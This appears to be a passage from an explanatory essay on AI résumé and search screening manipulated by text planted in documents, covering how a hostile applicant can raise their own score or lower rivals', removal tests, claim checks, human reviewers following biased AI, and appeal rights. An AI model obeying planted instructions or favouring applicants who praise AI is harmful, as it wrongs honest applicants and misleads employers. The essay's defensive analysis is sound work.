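| F | 73 | 43 | 73 | 73 |
| G | 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| H | 66 | 66 | 66 | 95 |
| I | 62 | 32 | 62 | 62 |
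| J | 58 | 28 | 58 | 58 |
| **Interviews** | A, B, C | H, A, B | A, B, C | H, A, B |

When the model reads all ten résumés together, H gets an interview without gaining any points. Scoring the résumés one at a time prevents this, because H's text isn't in the input when the model scores A, B or C. But H can still claim 95 points. C still has 84 points in the last column, but loses the interview because there are only three places. If the employer interviewed everyone with at least 80 points, C would keep the interview and the employer would waste some time on H.

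The fixed criteria limit how much one false claim can raise a score, if the model scores each criterion separately and software adds up the points. Say H's 66 points include 8 for certificates. Inventing certificates adds at most 12 points, which brings H to 78 and fifth place. To rise further, H would also have to lie about skills or experience, which gives the employer more to check.

The criteria must also limit the model to relevant evidence. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that models screening résumés can favour applicants who express trust in AI over equally qualified ones who don't. The researchers tested instructions that link each score to evidence relevant to the job. An employer can also require a quotation for each score, which a person or a simple program can check against the résumé.

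### Checking claims and removing documents

Checking a claim against an outside source catches false evidence that the model can't detect. The source has to be one that the applicant or seller can't control, and websites that cite each other don't count as separate sources. A recruiter could use a certifying body's own register, or call a former employer on a number the recruiter looked up independently.

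Checks take time, so it makes sense to start with the finalists. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking two claims for each of three finalists takes two hours, while doing the same for all ten candidates takes almost seven. If H's certificate is false, C moves up to third place and the recruiter spends another 40 minutes checking C. Checking claims doesn't help if H got an interview by lowering everyone else's score, because H's claims about themselves may all be true.

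An operator can find that kind of influence with a removal test, which means running the ranking again without one document. Nestaas and colleagues suggested that search services may need ways to trace a model's decision to individual pages, and a removal test does this roughly. In the second column of scores above, C has 54 points. If C's score rises to 84 without H's résumé, that résumé was lowering it.

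The operator can also remove just the suspicious passage. Barach compares each résumé with the same résumé without the planted text, and counts an attack as successful if the model followed a planted instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the applicant moved into the top category. This measures the damage better than counting planted passages, because many of them have no effect.

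Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each version of the input needs several runs. Testing ten documents by removing one at a time, with five runs per version, takes 55 runs, including five with nothing removed. An employer could run this test for a shortlist, but a search service could hardly run it for every question.

Removing one document at a time can also miss sellers who plant several. If three false pages recommend the same product, it may stay on top when one is removed because the other two still support it. Testing the removal of every page, pair and group of three from a set of ten requires 175 altered versions. Running each of those and the unaltered set five times takes 880 runs. Grouping pages that probably have the same owner and removing each group together takes fewer runs. Even then, the test shows only that the pages affected the answer, since removing an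 honest, well-researched review might change it just as much.

### People who follow a biased AI

Many organisations rely on human review as the final protection. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Researchers at the university tested how independent such reviewers are.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The researchers had checked with a separate group of people that these four were equally qualified. The fifth candidate had a background in a different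 occupation.

Each participant did the task four times, first without AI and then with three kinds of simulated recommendations in random order. The neutral AI recommended one candidate from each of the two groups. The moderately biased AI favoured one group at about the rate real models had in the researchers' simulations, or favoured the other group at the same rate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

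Participants chose three people, so anyone who passed over the unqualified candidate had to take two from one group and one from the other. Without AI, they favoured White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when a severely biased AI recommended the White candidates, and participants favoured the other group 91% of the time when the AI recommended that group instead. For low-status jobs, they followed the severely biased AI about 85% of the time. With moderate bias, their choices stayed within about six percentage points of the AI's.

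Participants who thought the recommendations were poor were still influenced by them. Random clicking does not explain the result, because Wilson and colleagues excluded the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, and nobody had planted text in the résumés. The candidates were also equally good, so following the AI didn't harm the imaginary employer. A reviewer might resist more if the AI recommended someone clearly worse. But near a cut-off, many candidates may be about equally good, so a reviewer has little reason to object.

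The university reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The paper's claim is more cautious because none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. The test is about racial stereotypes, so it would do little to help a reviewer notice planted text.

### When review helps

Earlier studies disagree about whether people correct an AI's bias or make it worse. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people chose candidates from written biographies with the help of different models. Some models reduced the bias in the joint decisions, while others increased it.

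*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), which Wilson and colleagues cite, provides clearer evidence that review can work, though it did not study hiring. Participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they could also see the AI's proposed route. Checking whether a route hits a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow.

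A recruiter needs reasons that are easy to check. "Six years as a warehouse manager, page 2, second job" takes seconds to verify, but checking "strong background in logistics" means reading the whole résumé. Reasons need to cite their source because a manipulated model can give faulty ones, as Roy and colleagues found.

The source shown to a reviewer should include both the page as a person sees it and the text the software extracted, with differences marked. Otherwise, a reviewer who opens the PDF sees a clean résumé and doesn't know what text the model received. When a recommendation comes from an assistant's memory, the reviewer likewise needs to see the stored note and who wrote it.

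Reviewers also have to see some of the items that the AI ranked low. Suppose software ranks 200 applicants and forwards the top ten. If three applicants raise their own scores enough to get into that group, they push three others down to places 11 to 13. A recruiter who always reads the next few résumés below the cut-off will see the three who were pushed out.

Text that lowers a rival's score can push the rival much further down the ranking, where only a random check would find them. If five strong applicants are among 190 rejected ones and the recruiter reads ten of the 190 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 24%. Over ten similar hiring rounds, the chance of finding at least one strong applicant rises to about 94%, so random checks are better for discovering that the system has a problem than for rescuing a particular applicant. Scoring each résumé separately makes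 these checks less necessary because no résumé can then lower another's score.

Having reviewers make some decisions before seeing the AI's ranking would also help. In the Washington experiment, people who received no recommendations treated the groups about equally. An employer could compare reviewers' unaided decisions with the AI's and investigate large differences.

### Appeal and reversal

Someone wrongly rejected by an AI can appeal only if they know the AI was involved. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that more transparency would help applicants act against discrimination, and note that few laws require audits of hiring systems. Applicants who lost a place to someone whose document contained planted text have the same problem, and they also can't see that document.

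In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. Although that case wasn't about hiring, the rule might also cover an employer whose recruiters nearly always follow the AI, even if a person signs the rejection letters.

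For an appeal to work, the employer has to keep the original file, the extracted text, the model version, the scores and the cut-off. A second reviewer should then assess the visible résumé without knowing how the AI ranked it, because a reviewer who sees the low score may repeat it.

Barach recommends sending résumés flagged for hidden text to a reviewer, with the evidence attached, instead of rejecting them automatically. The reviewer can ask the applicant where the hidden text came from, delete it, and have the rest scored again. An applicant whose hidden text came from someone else's template would then compete on their real qualifications.

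Appeals still won't help candidate C, who lost an interview to H and has no reason to suspect it, so only the employer can correct the error. When it finds planted text that affected a ranking, it should rerun the ranking without that text and contact anyone this adds to the shortlist. If it does so before the interviews, C loses nothing. If the job has already been filled, the employer can offer C an interview for the next opening, but that may be a long time away.
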